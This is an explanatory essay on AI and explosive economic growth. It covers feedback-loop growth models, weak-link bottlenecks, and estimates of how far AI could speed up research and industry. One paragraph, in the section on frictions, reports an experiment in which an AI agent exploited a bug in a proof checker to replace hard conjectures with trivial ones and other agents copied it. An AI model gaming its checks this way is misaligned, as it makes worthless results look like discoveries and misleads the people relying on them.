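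A simplified calculation shows how the loops combine. Suppose AI does the same share $f$ of tasks in every sector, people invest a constant share of income, and the human workforce stays the same size. Growth then explodes if

$$f\left(1+\frac{r_{\text{general}}}{\text{labour share}}+r_{\text{chips}}+r_{\text{software}}\right)>1$$

The 1 comes from using extra output to buy more computers, and the next term comes from better technology in the economy at large. With an $r$ of 0.32 for general technology, a labour share of 60%, and $r$ values of 5 for chips and 1.2 for software, the bracket adds up to about 7.7, so the threshold for $f$ is about 13%. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, reports the same threshold from their fuller model.

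If AI did all software research but only 5% of the work elsewhere, the simplified condition would hold whenever $r$ for software was above about 0.67. An explosion would not require $r$ for software to reach 1, because the rest of the economy would make up the difference.

In Davidson and colleagues' model, automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating a task in the production of ordinary goods. Most of the acceleration comes late. Automating 8% of tasks doubles the long-run growth rate, and automating another five percentage points brings the economy to the threshold for explosive growth.

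The paper's best-known result comes from a simulation in which AI does all software research and 5% of tasks in other sectors, and output reaches infinity within six years. Co-author Anton Korinek has since said that full automation of AI research could lead to a singularity in as little as three years, as Cole (2026) reports in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*.

The six years depend on several assumptions:

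- AI does all software research from the start. The simulation therefore gives no date for when companies will reach that point.
- Fast progress on some tasks makes up for slow progress on others. If machines did a thousand times more work on 13% of equally important tasks, total output would rise about 2.5-fold even if nothing else changed.
- The returns to research stay close to their historical values, even when research effort grows far faster than it ever has.
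- Money turns into working computers without long delays over factories, power or materials.

The assumption about slow tasks matters most because it rules out weak links, which are tasks that production cannot do without. Davidson and colleagues think weak links are important in reality. They show that explosive growth is still possible with weak links if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough, but the six-year simulation leaves them out. They also warn that an economy only just past the threshold could take many decades to reach the singularity.

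### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching singularity in American economic data. In his version of the argument, computing keeps getting cheaper and firms can easily use it in place of workers. Firms buy more and more of it, almost all income eventually goes to the owners of capital, and growth keeps speeding up.

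If this were happening, productivity and wages should be growing faster and faster, and the stock of capital should be rising quickly compared with output. Capital should also receive a growing share of income, and computers and software should make up a growing share of capital. Consumers should spend more of their money on information products. Nordhaus found that most of these signs were missing and concluded that a singularity was not near. Capital's share of income and the share of computers and software in the capital stock were rising, but so slowly that any singularity on those trends was many decades away.

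Nordhaus's data end before companies began using AI systems to do AI research. More recent figures would probably not change the answer yet, since Korinek told Cole that AI is still not visible in the economy-wide statistics. But Nordhaus's tests are better at detecting an acceleration that has begun than at predicting one, so they would give little warning if growth behaved as in Davidson and colleagues' model, where most of the change comes just before the threshold.

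### Erdil and Besiroglu's review

Erdil and Besiroglu weigh three arguments for explosive growth against nine objections. They set the threshold for explosive growth at 30% above the highest output of any previous year, so a quick recovery from a disaster would not qualify.

They start with the feedback between output and technology. If machines can do all the work, investment enlarges the workforce. Even with $r$ at 0.32, growth then accelerates if doubling the stock of machines raises output about 1.6-fold or more. That is a modest requirement, because duplicating every machine, office and factory should roughly double output. They admit that growth may depend more on institutions than these models allow, in which case a larger workforce might achieve less.

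Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that growth could accelerate without any new ideas if companies could add machine workers cheaply enough. Using an estimate that the human brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, they calculate that equivalent computing hardware would cost about $15,000 per worker. At that price, growth would reach 30% a year if people invested about a fifth of their income, which is in line with historical saving rates in Western countries. But the $15,000 covers only computing power and electricity. A machine that replaces a plumber or a nurse also needs a body, and the calculation assumes that software can use computing power as well as the brain does.

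The third argument is that automating many tasks within a few years would produce a surge in output, even if growth later slowed.

Regulation could keep growth below the explosive range, but Erdil and Besiroglu think this would generally take lasting cooperation between countries, despite the large rewards for any country that stopped cooperating. They also take seriously the possibility that land, energy or other scarce inputs would limit production, but they object that for many such arguments, nobody has calculated how much growth the limit would still allow. A shortage of land might, for example, stop an economy from growing forever without stopping it from growing 30% a year for a decade. They are less convinced by the objection that people will insist on goods and services made by other people.

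They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They advise against much confidence in that number, partly because it relies on models that economists have tested only on economies growing by a few percent a year.

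## Growth models in which the slowest tasks set the pace

Davidson and colleagues' six-year path to infinite output depends on fast tasks making up for slow ones, which many economists doubt is realistic. An airline with unlimited free pilots would still need mechanics, air traffic controllers and people to build the planes. Tasks like these are weak links, and the slowest of them limit total output.

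### How a weak link limits output

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, combine tasks with a standard formula:

$$Y=\left(\sum_i Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $Y$ is total output, $Y_i$ is the output of task $i$, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If a task becomes 10% cheaper than the others, firms use roughly $\sigma$ times 10% more of it. When $\sigma$ is below 1, the extra quantity doesn't offset the lower price, so the task's share of total spending falls.

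When $\sigma$ is one half, the formula simplifies to $1/Y = 1/Y_1 + 1/Y_2 + \dots$ If there are two tasks, each with an output of 2, total output is 1. Raising the first task's output to 20 raises the total to 1.8, and raising it to 2,000 raises the total to 1.998. No increase in the first task's output can take the total above 2 while the second task's output stays the same.

Jones and Tonetti also calculate the gain from making a whole group of tasks free and unlimited. If the group accounts for a share $s$ of all costs, output is multiplied by

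$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

With $\sigma$ at one half, this is $1/(1-s)$. Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would make the country about 2% richer. Making half of all tasks, measured by cost, free and unlimited would double output. Computer scientists know this special case as Amdahl's law, from a 1967 paper on parallel processors. The LessWrong essay *AI's Most Important Number Has Never Been Measured* applies it to professional work, where a job can go at most four times faster if a quarter of it can't be sped up.

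The table shows output after the change as a multiple of output before it.

| Tasks that become free and unlimited | $\sigma$ = 0.25 | $\sigma$ = 0.5 | $\sigma$ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Cognitive work (one third of costs) | 1.14 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half of all tasks | 1.26 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% of all tasks | 2.7 | 20 | 8,000 |

If the elasticity $\sigma$ were 1, every entry would be infinite. Its value matters little for software alone but a great deal once machines do nearly everything.

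These figures assume that nothing else changes, so the people who used to do the work don't move to other jobs. Jones and Tonetti assume that half of all wages pay for cognitive work, meaning tasks someone could do remotely on a computer. If those workers moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, those jobs would have twice as many workers. With $\sigma$ at one half, output would then double instead of rising by half.

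Jones and Tonetti set $\sigma$ at 0.3. They cite a review of many studies that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, and newer studies that put it between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these estimates as upper limits on $\sigma$, because firms can also respond to expensive labour by giving more tasks to machines.

Their other evidence comes from computers. A chip now has tens of millions of times more transistors than in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that pays for computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. The price of computing fell faster than its use grew, as an elasticity below 1 would imply.

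Training an AI system for a new task has a large fixed cost, so AI is cheaper than workers only for firms that do enough of that task. *AI and Scale* (2026) includes these costs in a model where the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour starts above 1 and later falls below it. Estimates based on decades of data on tractors and computers could therefore be wrong for the early years of AI.

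### Earlier versions of the argument

The argument goes back to *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. They treated AI as the latest form of automation and combined this view with the economist William Baumol's account of uneven progress. When productivity rises in only some industries, the others take up a growing share of spending, and overall growth slows towards theirs. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Benjamin Jones has since applied the same reasoning to research, where steps that are hard to improve limit how much AI can speed up discovery.

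According to the 2019 paper, however, growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

In 2024 Daron Acemoglu used task-based reasoning to estimate AI's effect on productivity over the next ten years, multiplying the share of work that AI can profitably take over by the savings on that work. If AI took over 5% of all work and made it 15% cheaper, for example, productivity would rise by only 0.75% in total. Jones and Tonetti report his estimate as less than 0.1 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and calculated 0.7 points a year. Over ten years, productivity would rise by less than 1% on his estimate and about 7% on theirs. Both estimates rest on what researchers in 2024 expected AI to do within a decade, so they are little guide to the effects of machines that could take over research.

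### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti used American data to test how much weak links have mattered. In their model, firms do each task with people or machines, whichever is cheaper. Firms switch to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch itself doesn't raise productivity. Productivity rises later, because machines keep improving at the task while people hardly do.

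Their main equation splits TFP growth into two parts:

$$\text{TFP growth} = \text{baseline} + \text{capital share}\times\text{machines' lead}$$

Total factor productivity in American private business grew 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023. Jones and Tonetti calculate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Weighted by capital's share of income, about 35%, that difference accounts for all of the growth. They calculate that the rest, which includes people getting better at their tasks and everything else that affects productivity, contributed at most −0.1% a year.

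To get these numbers, they needed to know which tasks firms had automated and when. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 tasks in each industry that people could in principle do and that were essential both in 1950 and today. They then asked it to estimate how far firms had automated each task at roughly ten-year intervals. By this measure, machines did about a third of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year, firms automated roughly 2% of the tasks people still did.

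Jones and Tonetti then calculated what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. They found that at least 87% of later TFP growth would have disappeared. Better machines would have made the automated third of tasks ever cheaper, but the other two-thirds would have limited output.

This result depends heavily on the inputs. The loss is 57% with $\sigma$ at 0.1 and 134% with $\sigma$ at 0.5, so in the second case productivity would have fallen. If the true automation rate were half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum lead of machines over people would drop from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the calculation would no longer show that automation mattered much. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic", and it needs an independent check before anyone relies on the 87%.

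Automation's contribution to past economic growth also depends on what counts as automation. If automation means only the moment when a task switches from people to machines, its contribution is zero. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, attributes around half of past growth to automation.

### Projections

Jones and Tonetti run two simulations of the economy's future. In both, the economy spends part of its output on research, which improves machines. The improved machines then take over more tasks, including research tasks.

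In the slower simulation, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have historically. Economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Average income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be if growth stayed constant.

The faster simulation assumes that machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, where their rate of improvement exceeds people's by 9.5 percentage points. Growth starts at 4.2% a year, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. If they do, growth eventually falls towards 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve.

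The slower simulation is closer to an explosion than 2.5% growth suggests. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the feedback in one number, and growth explodes if that number is above 1. It is 0.95 in the slower simulation and about 2 in the faster one. At 0.95, growth eventually reaches 19% a year but takes well over a century to get close.

The projections have changed between drafts, which are marked as preliminary. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes an earlier draft's projection that output would be 4% higher by 2040. In May, slides for Jones's talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) showed the slower path reaching 2.6% instead of 2.5%, and the faster one reaching 13%. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post on the revised paper, the economy reaches that 13% in 2040, and the elasticity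 is now 0.2.

Jones nevertheless said in the talk that he expected AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. His essay of the same title, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), adds that weak links may delay AI's benefits but bring its dangers sooner. A company gains little until nearly every link works, but an attacker can do great harm by breaking only one, for example by hacking the financial system.

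### Replies to the weak-links argument

Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 and thinks Jones's own model would produce it with different inputs. Growth in the model is slow because people continue to do essential tasks. Once machines do those tasks too, the slowest tasks improve at the pace of machines, and growth is no longer tied to human labour even if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is low. Bayesian Investor predicts that robots will be as capable as a typical person by around 2030 and that energy and other physical limits will become the new bottlenecks.

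This is a fair reading of the model, but the prediction about robots has much less support than the reasoning. It takes a trend in how long AI systems can work on cognitive tasks and applies it to physical work. Jones's counterexample is self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 US government race for driverless vehicles. He and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks, such as calming a patient with dementia at night or rewiring an old building, for at least several decades.

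Bayesian Investor replies that an industrial economy can expand without automating dementia care. That may be true of factories and power stations, but GDP gives more weight to whatever people spend more on. If manufactured goods became nearly free and most spending went on care, GDP could rise slowly even while factory output grew extremely fast.

Firms can also reorganise work so that a slow task disappears. A shop that lets customers pay by phone doesn't need a robot to operate the till. Agglomerations' *The Last Ten Per Cent* criticises treating a job as a checklist, because the remaining tasks can expand or change once machines take over the others. Jones and Tonetti allow for new ways of doing a task, such as tilling soil with a tractor instead of an ox, but their list of essential tasks is fixed. Letting the list change would not necessarily mean faster growth, since reorganised work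 can bring new essential tasks, such as checking the machines' work.

Weak links also attract investment because they are scarce and valuable. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which machines need data to become productive at a task. When tasks are poor substitutes for one another, firms put more capital into the tasks with little data, and automation keeps spreading. This fits Davidson and colleagues' finding that fast enough automation can overcome weak links.

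### Capability and efficiency in AI research

AI research has weak links of its own. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, therefore separates two kinds of progress instead of simply counting researchers. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much of that work each unit of computing power produces. Suppose a company has 100 human researchers and enough computers to do the work of another 100, and let $\sigma$ be one half. His equations then give these results:

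| Tasks AI can do | AI researchers | Research output, in human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | 100 | 200 |
| 50% | Unlimited | 400 |
| 90% | 100 | 200 |
| 90% | 10,000 | About 5,500 |

Large gains in output require both automating more tasks and adding more AI researchers. With half the tasks automated, even unlimited AI researchers cannot raise output above 400, because people still have to do the other half. Automating 90% of tasks without adding AI researchers does not raise output either, because the same computing power is spread over more tasks.

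For AI progress to keep accelerating on a fixed stock of computers, both of these ratios must be above 1:

$$r_E=\frac{g_{\text{efficiency}}}{g_{\text{research}}},\qquad r_C=\frac{g_{\text{capability}}}{(1-\sigma)\,g_{\text{research}}}$$

The $g$ terms are growth rates. Capability growth here means how quickly AI shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. AI never has to take over every task, as long as that share shrinks quickly enough.

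Tadepalli estimates that efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grow about 2.4-fold, so $r_E$ is 1.07, barely above the threshold. $r_E$ is the $r$ of the earlier software models, but based mainly on the cost of running AI systems rather than training them.

Tadepalli estimates capability using tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software, and estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work in AI research. This gives an $r_C$ of 3.45. If these estimates are right, capability is growing fast enough to remove the human bottleneck, and the supply of AI researchers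 is more likely to be the limit.

Both estimates are very uncertain. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. Knowing how fast efficiency improves would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than everything else in the calculation combined.

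The capability estimate also assumes that a task's length determines whether AI can do it. But deciding which experiment is worth running might take a good researcher ten minutes and still be beyond an AI system that can write software for hours. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need.

### Where the models disagree

Tadepalli's main estimates imply that better software alone would let AI take over more than two-thirds of the remaining human tasks in AI research every year. Jones and Tonetti's figure is about 2% for American private business, and about 4% even for the computer industry. Part of the gap arises because AI research is mostly done on computers. The figures also measure different things. METR tests which tasks an AI system can complete half the time, while Jones and Tonetti estimate what firms have actually automated.

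| Question | Jones and Tonetti | Models with faster growth | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can fast tasks make up for slow ones? | Only a little: $\sigma$ of 0.2 or 0.3 | Much more: $\sigma$ near 1 in the six-year simulation | Prices and spending for a fixed list of tasks |
| How fast do machines take over human tasks? | 2% to 4% of the remainder a year | Much faster than in the past | Regular counts by human experts |
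| Does AI research automate first? | No, at the same pace as everything else | Yes, far ahead of other work | Task-by-task records from AI companies |
| Will some essential tasks always need people? | Possibly a few per cent | None that would stop rapid growth | How well robots do care, repair and building work |

Economists can't settle the first question from AI's share of income alone. With an elasticity below 1, that share falls as AI gets cheaper but rises as AI spreads to new tasks. Economists would have to follow the same tasks over several years to separate the two effects.

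AI companies already have some of the data for the third. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic's staff have sorted the company's research on AI models into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by staff time, and rated how much of it AI does. They have published only the totals. The full list would let outsiders check whether the tasks still left to people are shrinking quickly or are the ones that delay everything else.

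Growth rates may not show for a long time whether every task will eventually be automated. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, an economy that eventually automates every task and one that never automates 3% of them grow at almost the same rate for the next 75 years.

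## How much faster research and adoption could go

A slow step can delay a single invention, just as it can delay a whole economy. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health designed a vaccine for a new coronavirus within two days of Chinese scientists publishing its genetic code in January 2020. American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. Faster thinking at the design stage could have saved at most two days out of those eleven months.

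### From idea to use

The design took so little time because researchers had done most of the thinking years earlier. Biologists had been trying since about 1990 to make medicines from messenger RNA, which carries a gene's instructions to the parts of a cell that build proteins. But injected RNA caused inflammation. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman published a way around this in 2005, but few other scientists took much notice for years. A superintelligence would probably have helped most at this stage, long before the pandemic, by forming the right hypothesis sooner and seeing that it mattered.

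Experiments on animals followed the two days of calculation, and an animal's immune system takes weeks to respond to a vaccine no matter how intelligent the experimenter is. The main human trial began in late July with 30,000 volunteers. Each received two injections four weeks apart, and the trial then had to run until enough people in the comparison group had fallen ill. A larger trial would have finished sooner, so either money or better planning could have shortened this stage.

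Companies normally build up production after a trial succeeds. In 2020 governments paid them to start before anyone knew whether the COVID-19 vaccines worked, which saved months without requiring anyone to think faster. Diffusion, the spread of an invention into everyday use, was the slowest stage for much of the world. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose.

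Amdahl's law puts a number on how much faster thinking can help. Let $w$ be the share of a project's time that goes on physical waiting, and let $k$ be how many times faster the thinking becomes. Better thinking may also make some experiments unnecessary, so let $e$ be the fraction of the waiting that remains. Then

$$\text{speed-up}=\frac{1}{\dfrac{1-w}{k}+w\,e}$$

If 30% of a project's time is spent waiting and every experiment is still necessary, unlimited thinking speed makes the project only 3.3 times faster. The table shows the speed-up in other cases.

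| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | Unlimited thinking speed | Unlimited speed, half the waiting removed | Unlimited speed, 90% of the waiting removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 33 |
| 60% | 1.6 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 17 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 11 |

Once thinking is ten times faster, speeding it up further does little to accelerate research. Researchers gain far more by reducing the number of experiments they need, which they can do by simulating a test, finding the answer in existing data or choosing better candidates to begin with.

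A field can also advance faster by running more projects at once, even if each takes as long as before. If ten vaccine trials run at the same time for eleven months, ten vaccines arrive instead of one. This works as long as no project has to wait for another's results.

### Amodei's estimate for biology

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, relies on this kind of parallel work in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines millions of copies of an AI system, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He rejects the idea that they would transform the world within days, and also the idea that they would add very little. He lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve:

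- The outside world has its own speed. Experiments on cells can take days or weeks, experiments on animals months, and experiments on people years or decades.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few results from accelerators to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict.
- Laws, habits and governments restrict what people can do. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators.
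- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Amodei expects these limits to slow progress a lot at first and less over time. AI systems might, for example, develop tests on cells that replace tests on live animals.

Dario Amodei thinks the most important discoveries in biology could come at least ten times faster. He estimates that the field makes about one such discovery a year, usually a new tool such as genome sequencing, and that these discoveries drive more than half of its progress. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests to him that talent is scarcer than laboratory time. Many could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Most such discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI systems could pursue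 many at once.

CRISPR is good evidence that a long delay can have little to do with experiments. But Amodei picked his examples with hindsight, and they don't show how many other discoveries had to wait for an instrument or a measurement. Researchers who make several major discoveries may also have larger laboratories and more money than their rivals.

Amodei predicts that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. Glenn Lockwood's notes on Amodei's essay quote a passage in which he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Both would require an average pace at least 100 times today's, so his doubt must be about how soon research could reach that pace. Lockwood agrees that the change would not come overnight.

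### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make a similar prediction for technology as a whole. They start with how quickly AI could add to the world's research effort. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 for a million tokens, or word fragments, from its GPT-3.5 model. Less than three years later, a better model cost about $0.04 for the same amount. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, while the computing power available for running models grows 2.5-fold. The number of AI researchers could therefore grow 25-fold a year, compared with about 4% for human researchers.

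MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI research effort as growing 600 times faster than human research effort, because they compare an increase of 2,400% with one of 4%. Measured by how often each doubles, AI research effort is growing about 80 times faster. They think AI will probably match the human contribution to research within two decades. At either rate, it would dominate total research soon afterwards.

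To estimate how much research effort improves technology, MacAskill and Moorhouse use the idea production function from the growth models, with $a$ at 0.75 and $b$ at 2.4. This puts $r$ at about 0.31, so research effort growing 4% a year improves technology by 1.25% a year. A century of progress in a decade would require technology to improve 12.5% a year, and therefore research effort to grow 40% a year.

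Effort would also have to jump at the start. Because $a$ is below 1, ten times faster progress takes more than ten times as much effort. The total increase over the decade is

$$10^{1/0.75}\times 1.4^{10}\approx 21.5\times 28.9\approx 620$$

Without the sudden jump, research effort would have to double roughly every year, or grow a thousandfold over the decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Their conservative scenario still easily exceeds that requirement. It assumes no further growth in the largest training runs and no self-reinforcing software progress, yet AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over ten years.

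AI research effort may grow more slowly than these figures. A footnote in the paper gives a more conservative way to convert training efficiency into running costs, which would reduce the 25-fold annual growth to about eightfold and the fivefold growth to about threefold. But threefold annual growth would still multiply effort more than 50,000-fold in a decade, so the argument still holds.

The research speedup depends heavily on how well thinking can replace experiments. Suppose thinking makes up 70% of research input and experiments 30%, and the number of experiments stays fixed. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, ten million times more thinking raises the combined input about 80,000-fold. At an elasticity of 0.75, even unlimited thinking raises it only 37-fold, and at one half only 3.3-fold. In that last case, a safety margin of ten times more thinking would not help,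 and fitting a century of research into a decade would require many more experiments.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think the number of experiments would grow. AI systems could direct more people, and later robots, to run them. Each experiment could also be far more informative, since it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to its design and analysis. In fields such as materials science, simulations could replace some experiments.

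They also argue that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology might supply a century of progress even if medicine and particle physics stood still. But they measure a century of progress by productivity growth across the whole economy, and a hundred years' worth of theorems would add little to that if most industries stayed as they were.

MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, unless people agree to slow AI down. In a 2024 survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the median respondent gave roughly even odds that a similar argument is right: that automated research will make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years.

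### Ten years of growing effective compute

Genewein and colleagues calculate that if effective compute keeps growing about tenfold a year, it will be ten billion times larger after ten years. For every copy of an AI system that companies can run today, they could then run more copies than there are people.

Rising investment is the part of this growth least likely to last. If investment grew 2.5-fold a year, it would rise about 9,500-fold in a decade, so even from $100 billion it would reach $950 trillion, several times the output of today's world economy. Genewein and colleagues therefore also consider what happens if investment stops rising. Better hardware and algorithms alone would cut the cost of a given AI task at least fourfold a year. A task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten.

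On this path, mental work that AI systems can already do, but only at great expense, becomes a cheap commodity even if the best models stop improving. Genewein and colleagues call this cognitive industrialisation. They acknowledge that costs could fall more slowly if useful work requires ever larger models, as it might in cyber-defence, where attackers would have better models too.

They also list seven frictions that could hinder AI progress beyond human level, but they don't claim to know which would only slow it and which could stop it for years.

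| Friction | How it could slow progress | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Developers run out of good human-made text to train on | Simulations, and data that AI systems generate |
| Money and resources | Investment, chips and energy can't keep up | Income from AI products and more efficient systems |
| Current methods | Today's kind of neural network may not reach human-level general intelligence | New methods, which AI may help to find |
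| Harder research | Each advance takes more effort than the last | Many more AI researchers |
| Human concepts | AI systems may recombine people's ideas without forming new ones | Learning directly from the physical world |
| Evaluation | Nobody has a fast, reliable test of general ability beyond human level | AI systems that help to write tests and judge results |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public opposition lead to restrictions | Economic and military competition |

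Genewein and colleagues doubt that the growing difficulty of research would be a large obstacle. The chip industry took four decades to increase its number of researchers 18-fold. A company with AI researchers might do the same in hours if it took computers off other work, or in weeks if it installed new ones. The extra researchers would speed up only the thinking, because they would still need experiments.

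They illustrate the problem of human concepts with a model trained only on writing from before Isaac Newton. They think it very unlikely that such a model could work out general relativity, because it would lack ideas such as universal gravitation and calculus. If AI systems do have this weakness, they would have to form new concepts from observation and test them in the physical world, so discovery would slow to the pace of experiments.

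A faster search also produces mistakes faster, so evaluation matters. Even in mathematics, where checking needs no laboratory, a faulty checker can make worthless results look like discoveries. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues (2026) in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected and eventually staged a boycott, but they could not punish the cheats.

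### Limits that faster thinking cannot remove

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error about a thousandfold. Amodei gives the example of three bodies moving under one another's gravity, which even a very powerful AI system could predict only slightly further ahead than people can now.

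Other problems have too many possible answers to check them all. Checking every combination of $n$ items takes $2^n$ steps, so each extra item doubles the work. Ten billion times more computing power would allow for only 33 more items.

But perfect answers are often unnecessary. Genewein and colleagues point out that no computer can search every possible game of chess, yet programs play extremely well with a tiny fraction of that effort. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern adds that AI systems could get more resources, and that a small advantage in intelligence can bring a disproportionate benefit. Both replies are convincing for chess, but for many other problems, we may only be able to learn how good a shortcut can be by finding one and trying it.

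Physical law also limits computers, since erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy and no signal can travel faster than light. Current AI systems may be very far from these limits. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that training could become between a billion and 10<sup>17</sup> times more efficient. A gain of about 100,000-fold would match the human brain's efficiency, and the rest assumes better learning material and better algorithms than the brain has. The top of the range is a hundred million times the bottom, so the estimate is little help in predicting when progress would stop.

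These limits rule out an all-powerful machine, but they don't settle whether a superintelligence could, for example, cure ageing.

### Factories that build factories

Even if there were many more inventions, factories would still have to make them. At present, if we keep adding machines, we eventually run short of people to operate them. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that this shortage would end if AI systems and robots could do almost all skilled work. Robots would then mine materials, build factories and power stations, and assemble more robots, which could do the same. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this an industrial explosion.

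They estimate, based on how fast industry now builds factories and robots, that output could double every few years or even every few months. Doubling every two and a half years would already be explosive growth. They think the peak could be even faster, since some living things double in days or weeks. However, an organism that copies itself from sugar and water has a much simpler supply chain than a chip factory.

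The start would be slower, because people would have to build the first capable robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse compared the general-purpose robots of 2025 to an extremely drunk person, but they expect AI to improve robots' control and mass production to lower their cost. They use solar power as their model for costs. Since 1976, installed solar capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold and the price has fallen more than 200-fold, or by roughly a quarter with each doubling of capacity. If robots followed the same pattern, a tenfold price cut would take about seven doublings of total production.

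Energy use has a lot of room to grow, but an economy that kept doubling would soon use up that room. People use energy equal to about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the sunlight falling on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts would provide a hundred times as much as people use now. Panels that convert a fifth of that light would need five times the area. An economy that doubled every year would need a hundred times as much energy in under seven years unless it became more energy-efficient. Fusion would not remove the limit, because reactors that produced half as much power as the sunlight reaching the Earth would warm the planet by tens of degrees. Solar farms in space could collect far more, but industry would have to build and launch them first.

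MacAskill and Moorhouse are equally unworried about materials, since people have used only a tiny fraction of the accessible iron, copper and silicon. A more immediate constraint is the time it takes to open a new mine, often more than a decade, partly because of permits and land disputes. If every robot needs copper and chips, the slower of these two supply chains determines the doubling time, however fast the robots can assemble one another.

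### The speed of institutions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products and spreading those products through society. Methods can improve within months, but Narayanan and Kapoor think the spread takes decades because organisations have to change their rules, retrain staff and find out what works.

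Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. Factory owners at first replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and gained little. The large gains came roughly forty years after the first power stations, once owners had rearranged factories around small motors and trained workers to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect particular caution where mistakes can kill, as in hospitals, because nobody can prove a system safe without using it in the real setting, at first on a small scale.

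The electricity example applies less well to new organisations. Old factories changed slowly partly because their owners had already paid for the buildings and steam engines. A new company that uses AI systems in every role would have no old layout to replace and few staff to retrain. It would still need customers, permits and suppliers, and many of these would depend on organisations that change at the usual pace.

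Competition could also pressure states to adopt superintelligence faster. Genewein and colleagues describe a theory in which states that adopt powerful technology survive and expand while those that resist lose influence, whether or not the technology makes people better off. But competition has not always had this effect. Several rich countries limited or abandoned nuclear power for decades, despite its obvious economic and strategic value.

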